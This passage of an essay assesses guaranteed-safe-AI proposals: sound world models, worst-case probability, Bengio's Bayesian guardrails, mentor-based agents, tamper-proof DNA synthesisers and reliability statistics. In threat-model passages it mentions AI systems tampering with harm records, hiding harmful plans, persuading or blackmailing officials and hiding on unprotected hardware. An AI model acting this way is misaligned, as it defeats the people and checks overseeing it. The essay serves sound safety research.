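| Lowest friction the model allows | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Highest speed provably safe with 20 m clear |
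|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.3 m | 60 km/h |
| 0.3 | 17 m | 39 km/h |
| 0.1 | 51 m | 23 km/h |
| 0.01 | 510 m | 7 km/h |
| 0 | never stops | 0 km/h |

The proof is equally correct in every row of the table. With each row down, the model becomes harder to violate and the vehicle becomes less useful. In the last row, the guarantee is vacuous because the only provably safe policy is to stay parked.

Ammann gives a biological example with the same trade-off. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This doesn't require predicting how ill the virus would make people. Ammann accepts that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to get into cells too.

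### Possibilities without odds

Friction is a single number with a natural worst case, but other parts of a world model, such as people, need other ways of allowing for uncertainty.

A probabilistic model might give a 2% chance that a pedestrian standing at the kerb steps out in the next second. If the real figure on this street is 10%, any risk calculated from the model is wrong. A nondeterministic model lists stepping out and staying put as possibilities without giving odds, so it can't be wrong about the odds. But it also leaves out how rarely people step out at the last moment. If a pedestrian stepping out that late would make a collision unavoidable, nobody can use the model to prove that it's safe for the car to pass a pedestrian at speed.

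Dalrymple and colleagues still suggest this kind of model for human behaviour, because they doubt that any model of it could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They point out that a model with both qualities would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

Imprecise probability, which uses sets of probability distributions, lies between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with an urn of 90 marbles, 30 red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, and the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds. If blue meant harm, a cautious assessor would use two thirds. The set also records that blue and yellow together have a chance of exactly two thirds, a fact that would be lost if each colour only had its own range. Keeping such facts lets a model rule out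 more possibilities while remaining just as sound.

Modellers who know only a quantity's range often pick a single distribution, usually one that gives every value equal weight. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, a chapter on validating computer simulations, Bradley (2019) explains that this choice is less neutral than it looks, because equal weights on one quantity mean unequal weights on another that depends on it. If every road friction value between 0.1 and 0.7 is equally likely, the vehicle has a 12.5% chance of needing more than 29 metres to stop. If every stopping distance between 7.3 and 51 metres is equally likely, the chance is 50%. Both assumptions are meant to express the same ignorance. Modellers can avoid the choice by using the set of all distributions over the range.

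Infra-Bayesian probability develops this idea for an AI that learns and acts. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa point out that the world contains the AI and may contain even more complex systems, so the AI can't compute an exact description of it. They propose that the AI learn properties of the world instead. For example, an AI that observes a stream of bits might learn that every other bit is 0 and nothing about the rest. Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property, and it plans for the worst of them. It can also assign probabilities to several such hypotheses, and then it assumes the worst only about what each one leaves open.

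An agent that plans for the worst case can lose its reason to follow the plan once it learns something new. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then calls heads or tails, without knowing which of two worlds it is in. In the first world, it scores a point for a correct call. In the second, it scores half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever it calls, and if the coin lands heads it scores a point for calling "tails" and nothing for calling "heads". The best plan is always to call "tails", which guarantees an average of at least half a point, while calling the coin correctly guarantees only a quarter. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case for either call is zero, so an agent that looks only forward has no reason to keep to its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating fixes this by still counting what the agent would have earned had the coin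 landed the other way.

The practical work is at an early stage. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It outperformed standard agents in the worst case on small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

These methods give engineers precise ways to write down a cautious model. They don't supply the evidence that the limits in it are correct.

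### Where the lower limit comes from

An engineer whose model assumes a minimum friction of 0.3 needs a reason to think that real friction stays above it. Suppose measurements have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts 0.3 eight standard deviations below the mean. If friction follows a normal distribution, the probability of a value that low is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. A vehicle that reached a new stretch of road every second would encounter friction that low about once in 50 million years, well within a tolerance of one in a million per year.

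The data alone do not support anything close to this. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a quantity falls at least k standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), whatever the shape of its distribution. For k = 8, that limit is 1/65, or about 1.5%. If the vehicle meets one new stretch of road per second, it could meet one that far below the mean about once a minute.

Some roads would reach this limit. If 64 stretches in every 65 have a friction of 0.706 and the other one, covered in wet leaves, has 0.3, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25 trillion, entirely because of the assumed shape of the distribution.

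Plotting a few hundred measurements from that road would probably reveal the leaves. But if slippery patches made up one stretch in a million, several thousand measurements would probably miss them all, and the bell curve would still give 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. To rule out patches at that rate without assuming a shape for the distribution, an engineer would again need about three million measurements from the roads the vehicle will use, with none below 0.3. The statistical limit therefore applies to any bound supported only by counting.

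Bradley quotes a similar warning from two specialists in engineering simulation. When modellers know only the ranges of some parameters but assume probability distributions for them, they can conclude that extreme results are very improbable. The specialists call that conclusion "grossly inappropriate".

### Safety margins

Engineers usually deal with this by staying well away from the tail instead of calculating it. They might design brakes for a friction of 0.3 although the roads measure 0.7. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such a margin works only if the system responds smoothly to change and some identifiable stress makes failure more likely.

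Braking meets both conditions. Low friction is the stress, and slightly lower friction means a slightly longer stop. If friction falls to 0.29, the vehicle needs 17.6 metres to stop instead of 17, which is still within the 20 metres it has clear. It hits something only if friction falls below about 0.25. Small violations of the model are therefore harmless, and the engineer knows this from a formula, without counting violations.

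Software meets neither condition. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that is almost identical to them, and there is usually no scale on which inputs get steadily harder. Heavy load on an operating system is somewhat like a stress, but Littlewood and Strigini found that its effect on a computer's behaviour was not clearly understood, so they valued stress tests mainly for finding bugs. Even in mechanical engineering, extra strength can give false confidence, because reinforcing one part of a structure may shift the strain to a part that wasn't designed to take it.

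Some quantities in a world model for a capable AI, such as temperatures, loads and doses, often allow a safety margin. A margin is much harder to define for how someone will act after a long conversation with an AI, or for which programs on a network have an exploitable flaw. Without a scale from mild to severe, a modeller who wants to be safe has to treat nearly every outcome as possible, and the guarantee soon becomes vacuous.

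Smooth behaviour isn't always enough either, because small errors grow in chaotic systems. Bradley describes a simple mathematical example in which a model's error is below one in a thousand at each step. After about eight steps, the model can predict that a quantity is almost certainly below 0.5 when it is almost certainly above. A sound model would have avoided this mistake, but only by allowing both answers, so it wouldn't have helped in choosing between them.

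As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the AI for a limited period, then switching it off or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The range of possibilities widens less over a short period. This approach suits a vehicle, whose mistakes show within seconds, but it helps less with an AI that designs organisms or drugs, because the harm may appear long after the period ends.

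### Keeping every plausible theory

A fixed range depends on the judgement of whoever chose it. Yoshua Bengio proposes that an AI keep many theories of the world and use data to determine which remain plausible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a theory gets more weight if it fits the observations and if it is simple, for instance because it has a short description. A guardrail can then block any action that would be too dangerous under one of the plausible theories, even if it would be safe under most theories.

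Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest of its members' estimates of harm, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

Bengio and colleagues' first theorem covers observations that are independent and all come from the same source. It concerns the theory with the largest product of current weight and predicted probability of harm. Once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory predicts. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and they call the independence assumption unrealistic.

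The second theorem does not require that assumption. Theories are ranked by weight, and each is kept if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the kept set. The highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is then never below the true probability, however long the AI runs.

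Suppose the true theory starts with a generous 1% of the weight and the guardrail is allowed to fail with probability one in a million. Then α has to be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory with a hundred-millionth of the weight can still block an action. The true theory may well start with much less than 1%. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight, one that takes a thousand bits to write down starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. α then has to be far smaller, and the guardrail has to keep an enormous number of strange alternatives.

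This kind of caution helps when the data can't be used to distinguish between theories. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which "harm" means that harm occurred and another in which it means that somebody recorded harm. The two fit the data equally well until the recording fails. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so an AI could avoid tampering with the records even though no tampering has ever happened.

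The theorems require the true theory to be on the list with some initial weight. Aryal and colleagues consider this implausible for an AI in open-ended use, for the same reason as Diffractor and Vanessa. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the weight concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to it overall, and these can still be wrong about rare disasters. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether similar bounds could work with partial theories, which would remove the need for one complete, correct model.

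Even with the true theory on the list, the method is still subject to the statistical limit. Suppose a rival theory agrees with the true one except that it predicts the AI will cause a fatal accident about once in 100,000 years. A guardrail that enforces a limit of one in a million per year has to block the AI for as long as the rival stays on the list. Each year without an accident lowers the rival's relative weight by only one part in 100,000. If the two theories start with equal weight and α is 10⁻⁸, the rival drops out after about 1.8 million years. An assessor could give the rival negligible weight from the start, but only with good reason, and that reason would then be the real evidence for safety.

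Bengio and colleagues tried their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a payout exceeds a limit. The agent has a list of 1,024 formulas, one of which determines the average payouts, but it doesn't know which. The second theorem's assurance is strongest when α is close to zero. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, its guardrail blocked almost every action at those values, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1 it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all the formulas, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

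In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address excessive caution by giving the agent mentors. The agent believes that a very large loss is possible, although real rewards never go below zero. After a long run of good results, it therefore avoids novel schemes that might plausibly bring that loss, and when its expected reward drops below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent needs the mentors' guidance less and less often, and that its average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the agent, acting on its own plan, never triggers an event with a simple enough description unless a mentor has triggered it before. The agent can still do some useful work, but the protection is only as good as the mentors, and it doesn't cover events that take a long description.

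The other paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is about whether the AI that estimates the risks is honest. It proposes training a predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk of not answering. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail, is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group that fits the training data about equally well. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, because hiding a harmful plan takes many coordinated errors and nothing in training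 rewards them.

This guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough for that reasoner to recognise the hazards. They also exclude harm caused by honest mistakes, so a predictor could satisfy the theorem and still miss a slippery patch that the data did not reveal.

### Whether a sound model can be useful

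Zac Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop that produced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and likes formal methods as an addition to current practice. But Hatfield-Dodds finds it absurd to claim that anyone can build sound, non-vacuous over-approximations, or verify non-trivial safety properties, for the systems that matter. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI talk about closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility but about advanced AI in general when defending its importance. A working demonstration would be more persuasive than further papers, and Hatfield-Dodds has a bet on the matter.

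Ammann responds by limiting the approach to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann doesn't recommend it for making chatbots safe, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. Many narrow applications could still together provide broad protection, especially for critical infrastructure, and AI assistants should greatly reduce the work of writing the models.

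Ammann also argues that a model can leave out most of the detail, and cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its engineers trained it in simulation and had most trouble with the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. They represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. This shows that a simple model can be very useful, but not that it can be sound. A safety proof needs a limit on the model's worst error, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified one for the springs. The robot can play well without that limit because an occasional bad prediction only loses the robot a point.

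Human psychology is the hardest case for a sound model. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would over-approximate it, given that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit people. Ammann's proposal largely avoids modelling people by restricting what the AI can communicate. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification, it can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to manipulate anyone. Few tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, so Ammann would also consider a looser rule that limits how much choice the AI has.

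Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a similar approach for DNA synthesis. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and list them as permitted, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The world model then covers a machine and its possible attackers rather than all of human disease, so it is much easier to make sound. The guarantee is useful as long as the list includes enough sequences to make the machine worth using.

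## The case for relying on established science

The slippery patches in the last example were hard to rule out because the only evidence about the road came from measuring the road. Many limits in a world model have better support because they follow from laws that physicists and chemists have tested in many other settings. For example, an engineer can assume that a battery cannot deliver more energy than its chemicals store without watching that battery for three million years. The evidence for the laws behind that assumption also supports a model derived from them.

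The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro build on this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where they propose "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices that check a formal rule before they act and cannot act against it. They want such hardware in DNA synthesisers, drones, computer chips and chip factories, so that a terrorist with a powerful AI would meet a barrier at every stage of an attack. They compare the barrier to a law of nature, saying the hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could run a perpetual-motion machine. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, apply the same thinking to the AI's surroundings in their level-4 world models.

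The argument needs four premises:

1. Known physics is accurate at every energy and field strength the system will meet.
2. The AI keeps the system within that range.
3. Engineers can get from the basic laws to a usable model, with a proven limit on the errors they introduce along the way.
4. The real device and its surroundings match the description that the model starts from.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, it must fail in some situation the axioms allow, and a malicious AI may find that situation. This argument holds for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description. For a computer operating in the world, the property may fail only in situations that the axioms allow but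 that cannot actually occur. The system may then be safe even though the axioms are too weak to prove it.

### Physics at everyday energies

The support for known physics is very strong. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, bases this claim on effective field theories, which describe nature up to some energy and leave out whatever happens above it. Such a theory specifies the range in which it applies. Carroll argues that once physicists have tested it throughout a range, they can be confident that it will stay accurate there, whatever they later discover outside. Their best current theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity, and they have tested it at all the energies that matter in biology, chemistry and technology. Omohundro, who relies on Carroll's paper, puts the tested limit at about 10¹¹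 electronvolts, far above the energy needed to break a chemical bond, which is less than 10 electronvolts.

Frank Wilczek, another physicist, similarly argues in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that experimenters have tested the equations more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than chemists or engineers need.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". The history of physics suggests that this is a small worry. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity a century ago, but engineers still use Newton's to design bridges because the two theories give almost exactly the same results for bridges. Any new theory has to reproduce the results that experiments have already confirmed.

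*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions, on more philosophical grounds, whether small things always determine large ones. People believe they do because they have seen it in ordinary objects, such as cloth woven from threads, but this intuition may not extend to the subatomic world. A modeller can mostly avoid the question by starting from laws that engineers have tested at the scale of the device, such as those of elasticity.

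One critic of Omohundro made the more practical objection that nobody can calculate what fundamental physics predicts for turbulence or for most manufacturing processes, so nobody would know if the predictions were wrong. Defenders reply that a new force strong enough to affect these processes would almost certainly have shown up in the extraordinarily precise measurements made on single atoms. This is a good reason to believe the laws, but it doesn't make the calculations easier.

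### Keeping the system inside the tested range

Dalrymple and colleagues would write the second premise into the safety specification, so the verifier would have to prove that the AI never moves the system outside the domain where the theories are known to be accurate. Without this requirement, an AI could do harm in conditions that the proof doesn't cover.

This condition is fairly easy to enforce for fundamental physics. The Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach about 10¹³ electronvolts, and an AI would have trouble building anything similar unnoticed. Omohundro suggests using known physics to calculate how much time and energy the AI would need. Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

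Natural events violate the condition even when no AI is involved. Cosmic rays above 10¹¹ electronvolts hit the atmosphere constantly, and one that physicists detected in 1991 had as much energy as a baseball thrown at 95 km/h. A model that excluded these rays would be wrong every day. It has to include their effects on equipment, such as flipped bits in computer memory, which engineers can measure.

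The models that engineers use every day are valid over much narrower ranges. The usual equations for a steel beam hold until the steel starts to yield, and those for a pump hold until bubbles form in the liquid. An AI can leave these ranges by ordinary means, such as running the pump too fast. The specification therefore needs a long list of ordinary operating limits. Engineers already know many of them, but physics doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

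### From laws to devices

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the third premise still needs work. One of their challenges for other researchers is to "quantify and bound errors" that arise from approximating a physical system as a computation. They suggest starting with the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use.

Semiconductors show why this is difficult. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, and for decades the standard way to calculate it from quantum mechanics has been density functional theory. The simpler versions of this method give about half the measured value for silicon. Researchers know the size of this error from measuring silicon, since no theorem gave it in advance. Chip designers use the measured value, which is very reliable, but that reliability comes almost entirely from measurement rather than from the underlying laws.

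Omohundro's critic argued that most engineering is like this. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, fill the gaps with data, and overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. A defender answered that when physicists simplify, they know at each step what they are leaving out and why it should be small. Both can be right, because knowing why an effect should be small is enough for a good estimate, but a safety proof needs an upper bound on the effect.

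Even a perfect derivation would not establish the fourth premise, that the real device matches its description. In a 2024 critique of the approach, Andrew Dickson asks how anyone could tell that a machine is the one described in the proof, since it might have a defective transistor or a hidden backdoor. A full inspection could mean taking the machine apart down to its smallest components, and the inspector would learn a lot that is useful for attacking it. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof certificate to a particular system, but accepts that people would also need to trust the hardware. Much of that trust has to come from testing samples. If 3,000 parts sampled from a production line all work, testers can be 95% confident that the defect rate is no more than about one in a thousand.

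The laws of physics also describe how a state changes, but not what the initial state is. Dickson quotes a footnote in which Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Ammann answers that a cautious model needs only a range for each starting value. Such a range is easy to supply for the temperature of a tank, but much harder for the contents of a cell.

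The last difficulty is that a model can leave out influences that matter. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Six people died, and one estimate put the cost of replacing the bridge at $1.7 billion. The laws of mechanics held throughout, and a proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would have been correct, but it would not have covered a collision with a ship. The designers of the Castle Bravo test had made a similar omission.

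Omohundro cites the Baltimore bridge collapse as a reason for more proof, since designers could have required the bridge to survive a collision and the ship to keep control after a power failure. A sceptic replied that such accidents often begin with cut corners in construction, operation or maintenance, which a verified design does not prevent. Omohundro would extend formal rules to those stages, with trustworthy records of each part's manufacture and repair. That might help a great deal, but someone would still have to anticipate that a ship could hit the bridge.

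### How much of the evidence carries over

An assessor can judge inherited evidence with the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula for a perfect record. Littlewood and Strigini, who applied the formula to software development methods, distinguish two sources of error in such an argument. The sample may be too small, or the new product may not belong to the population the sample came from.

Physical laws are tested an enormous number of times. A processor with ten billion transistors, each switching ten million times a second, tests semiconductor physics 10¹⁷ times a second. If each switch counts as a successful trial, one second of operation implies that the next switch has about a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of failing. This is far below the limit of 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step that an AI acting once a second would need to meet.

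But those are trials of the law, in chips that work. An assessor needs to know whether a particular team left something out when it built a particular model from the law. The relevant trials are earlier models built in the same way for similar systems. If a hundred of those had all held up, the expected chance that the next one is flawed would be one in 102. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take about a million earlier models that all held up. The risk of harm is lower than the chance of a flaw, because only some flawed models lead to harm, but the assessor also needs evidence of how much lower.

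Similarity is also hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and they find no accepted way to measure this. They also mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers traced the outage to a recent software update, which had made the switches different in an important way from the ones with the excellent record, even though they looked similar.

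Mechanical engineers have an easier time, because a formula can express how similar two steel beams are. They also change designs in small steps and keep them simple, which Littlewood and Strigini recommend wherever possible. The inherited evidence is therefore strongest for conventional designs, such as a pump much like ten thousand earlier pumps. An advanced AI would be most valuable for designing things nobody has built before, where less of the evidence applies. Even when running familiar equipment, the AI may use settings no human operator has tried.

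### Chips, machines and power grids

Digital hardware is the best case, because engineers design it to behave like its model. In a classic family of logic chips, a chip sending a 0 must output no more than 0.4 volts, and the next chip must read anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Noise of up to 0.4 volts therefore does no harm, and the next chip sends a clean signal, so small errors don't accumulate. Within stated limits of voltage and temperature, engineers can bound a chip's logical behaviour and timing, and they can measure how often its parts fail. Surprises still happen. In Rowhammer, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the rows beside it.

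Engineers can bound the loads, pressures, speeds and stored energy of mechanical plant, often without a simulation. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, the total energy E stays constant, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the stiffness of the spring. With one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight swings. Wear, corrosion and poor maintenance are harder to bound, because they change the machine that the equations describe.

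Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how little of a mission such proofs have covered so far. Engineers formally checked the design of a computer that guided the landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about whether a transistor would fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so eliminating the software risk would still leave most of the danger.

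Ammann lists power grids among the suitable domains. They depend on millions of people, but Ammann argues that individuals' unpredictable choices can average out. If a million households each have a 1% chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment, and they decide independently, total demand is about 20 megawatts and almost always stays within 5% of that. But when a popular televised football match ends, many households turn their kettles on together. The only limit that holds whatever people do is 2,000 megawatts, with every kettle on at once. A grid built to meet that limit would cost far more, so operators rely on knowledge of people's habits.

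### Dickson's case against modelling biology

Dickson's general objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a set of symbols that captures the physical world. No engineered product today comes with a proof of what it will do in the world. Despite years of heavy investment, self-driving cars still rely on rough models and noisy sensors. Dickson argues that proofs about physical outcomes would be so valuable that manufacturers would already be selling products with them if they were practical.

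Biology is the main example. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an AI that designs biochemicals and would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can do harm in several ways. It might encode a new virus, for example, or someone might insert it into a person's cells. Dickson says that to predict precisely what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body together over several years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", a bacterium that researchers had stripped down to the genes it needs. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them much larger and more complicated.

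The starting data would be just as hard to get. Dickson cites a map of human brain tissue that scientists at Google and their collaborators completed in 2024. It covers a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and takes up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes. People had checked only a few hundred of the fragment's 57,000 cells for errors.

In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the minimal cell's whole life cycle of about 100 minutes, in which it grows, copies its DNA and divides. Their simulation covers five times as long a period as the 2022 one and includes changes in the cell's shape. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), the work took many years and vast computing resources.

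A year in a human body would still equal about 2 × 10¹⁷ of these runs, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never affected each other. The model also does not follow from physical law alone. Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth, and the University of Illinois News Bureau reports that they repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. This is a sensible way to do science, but the resulting model's authority comes from experiments on one bacterium, and it would not be at level 4.

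Dickson goes too far in assuming that a guarantee requires a precise simulation. The limit on the spring holds without one, and so would Ammann's check of whether any viral protein can let a virus into human cells. But biology mostly lacks quantities like energy that limit how much harm is possible. Ammann's check covers only infection, not toxins or the deliberate insertion of DNA, and it is sound only if we know every way a virus can enter a cell.

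Advocates hope that AI will speed up the work. Dickson expects it to help more with finding proofs than with building models, and AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs. That progress may not carry over to biology, because an AI can use a proof checker to find out within moments whether a proof is correct, while testing a claim about a cell may take months in a laboratory.

### An approved list in place of a prediction

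Omohundro answers Dickson by pointing to the approved list of DNA sequences, which avoids the biological question of which sequences are safe. He says he and Tegmark never proposed a system to work that out, although the phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests one.

The biosafety board would digitally sign each sequence it approves, and the synthesis machine would check the signature before making anything. If sensors inside the machine detected tampering, it would erase its cryptographic keys and stop working. Omohundro notes that anyone can now buy a synthesis machine without such controls for a few thousand dollars.

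A proof that the machine keeps to the list still rests on a few assumptions about the world. Digital signatures are secure only if certain calculations are too hard for an attacker. Mathematicians believe this but have not proved it, and Omohundro would treat it as an explicit axiom. The sensors must also detect "every physically possible attack", using measurements of temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. Tegmark and Omohundro would like this proved, and list it as another open challenge. They also warn that an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose to disable the machine.

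The board might also approve a sequence whose danger nobody has recognised, or several harmless pieces that someone could join together in an ordinary laboratory. Its members would be relying on the same incomplete knowledge of biology that makes a predictive model impossible. But they can be far more cautious than a model that has to judge every possible sequence, because they can leave out anything unfamiliar. This slows down legitimate research on new sequences, though such a restriction is easier to accept for a DNA synthesiser than for most uses of AI.

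### People who may do anything the equipment allows

The same approach can work for human behaviour. The world model of a chemical plant can allow for operators pressing any button at any time. If an interlock physically prevents two dangerous valves from opening together, a safety proof based on it holds whether the operator is careful, drunk or deceived by an AI. The proof doesn't require a theory of psychology, because the equipment limits what any operator can do.

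Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to enforce the conditions for launching nuclear weapons, because they expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge. The people who write those conditions would then need protection from the same pressures, which Tegmark and Omohundro would provide partly through formal voting rules for any change.

The method stops working when people can do serious harm without the protected equipment. If the model allows the reader of an AI's message to do anything a person can do, including setting fire to a building or starting a war, the verifier can't prove any message safe. To get a useful guarantee, the modeller has to assume that people won't do certain things after reading certain messages. No established science supports such an assumption at anything like the one-in-a-million level. Dickson adds that a chatbot's makers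 can't know where its answers will end up, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

### Catastrophes outside this scope

Within these limits, established science could support guarantees against events such as an AI bringing down a power grid through its control system, a protected synthesiser making smallpox, or a secured data centre running a forbidden program. Any of these could cause more than a billion dollars in damage, and the first two could kill far more than a hundred people.

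The scope excludes harm that works through people's beliefs and choices, such as large-scale manipulation or an AI gaining power by persuading officials. It also excludes new pathogens whose danger nobody has recognised, and anything made on unprotected equipment. Some of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also look doubtful, such as an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate and one that gives medical advice using a model of the human body. Both depend on systems that science only partly understands, and the climate is a standard example of chaotic dynamics, which Ammann's restriction is meant to exclude.

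Even a perfect guarantee for the machines inside the scheme would not cover what an AI could do on hardware outside it. Omohundro calls the possibility of an AI hiding itself "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous.

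## The case for combining proof, tests and conservative judgement

Established science can make an assessor confident in a world model, but not certain of it. A group of software reliability researchers, most of them at City, University of London, has worked out how to use that confidence. They treat a proof as evidence that a dangerous fault is absent altogether, and state the remaining doubt as a probability. The assessor then makes worst-case assumptions about the fault in case it does exist, and tests as much as is practical to limit the risk from it.

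### The probability of perfection

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, call a system perfect if it will never fail in its intended environment, however long it runs. They argue that perfection can be easier to believe in than a tiny failure rate. Someone who claims that a program fails once in a billion hours seems to concede that it has a fault, and must then explain why the fault almost never causes a failure. Proof, inspection and a simple design are reasons to believe that the designers made no mistakes, but they are little help in estimating how often the program would fail if the designers had made some.

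Perfection also covers a whole lifetime of use. Suppose the owner of a reactor shutdown system wants 99% confidence that it will never fail when needed. A 99% probability that the system is perfect is enough, however many demands it faces. If the owner relies on a probability of failure per demand instead, it must be no more than about one in 10,000 for a lifetime of 100 demands, and about one in a million for 10,000 demands.

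For guaranteed safe AI, perfection has to include the world model as well as the proof.

An assessor could estimate a system's probability of perfection from the record of its development method. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, eight earlier systems without a fault would give a probability of 0.9 for the next one. But nobody can know that the earlier systems had no faults, only that they ran for a long time without trouble. An assessor could also start from the share of faults that a verification method usually catches, if anyone had measured it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

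### What a probability of 0.9 is worth

Suppose an assessor can justify a probability of 0.9 that the system, including its world model, has no dangerous fault, but has no idea how often the system would fail if it did have one. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) derives the most pessimistic reliability prediction consistent with this belief and a period without failures.

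They prove that the worst case assigns all of the remaining 0.1 probability to a single failure rate. If that rate were very high, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the test, so a clean test would nearly rule out a fault. If it were very low, the system would be unlikely to fail later, so the worst rate is somewhere in between.

Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through t hours without failing. Its chance of getting through 2t hours is then x². After t clean hours, the chance of another t clean hours is

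(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

This is smallest when x is about 0.487, where it equals 0.974. So whatever the failure rate of a faulty system, the assessor can be at least 97.4% confident that the next t hours will be free of failures. An assessor with no prior belief could claim only 50%.

The same calculation works for longer and shorter periods:

| Time ahead, compared with the clean record | Worst-case chance of no failure, starting from 0.9 | Chance of no failure with no prior belief |
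|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 0.996 | 0.909 |
| Equally long | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| 10 times as long | 0.927 | 0.091 |
| 100 times as long | 0.905 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 times as long | 0.901 | 0.001 |

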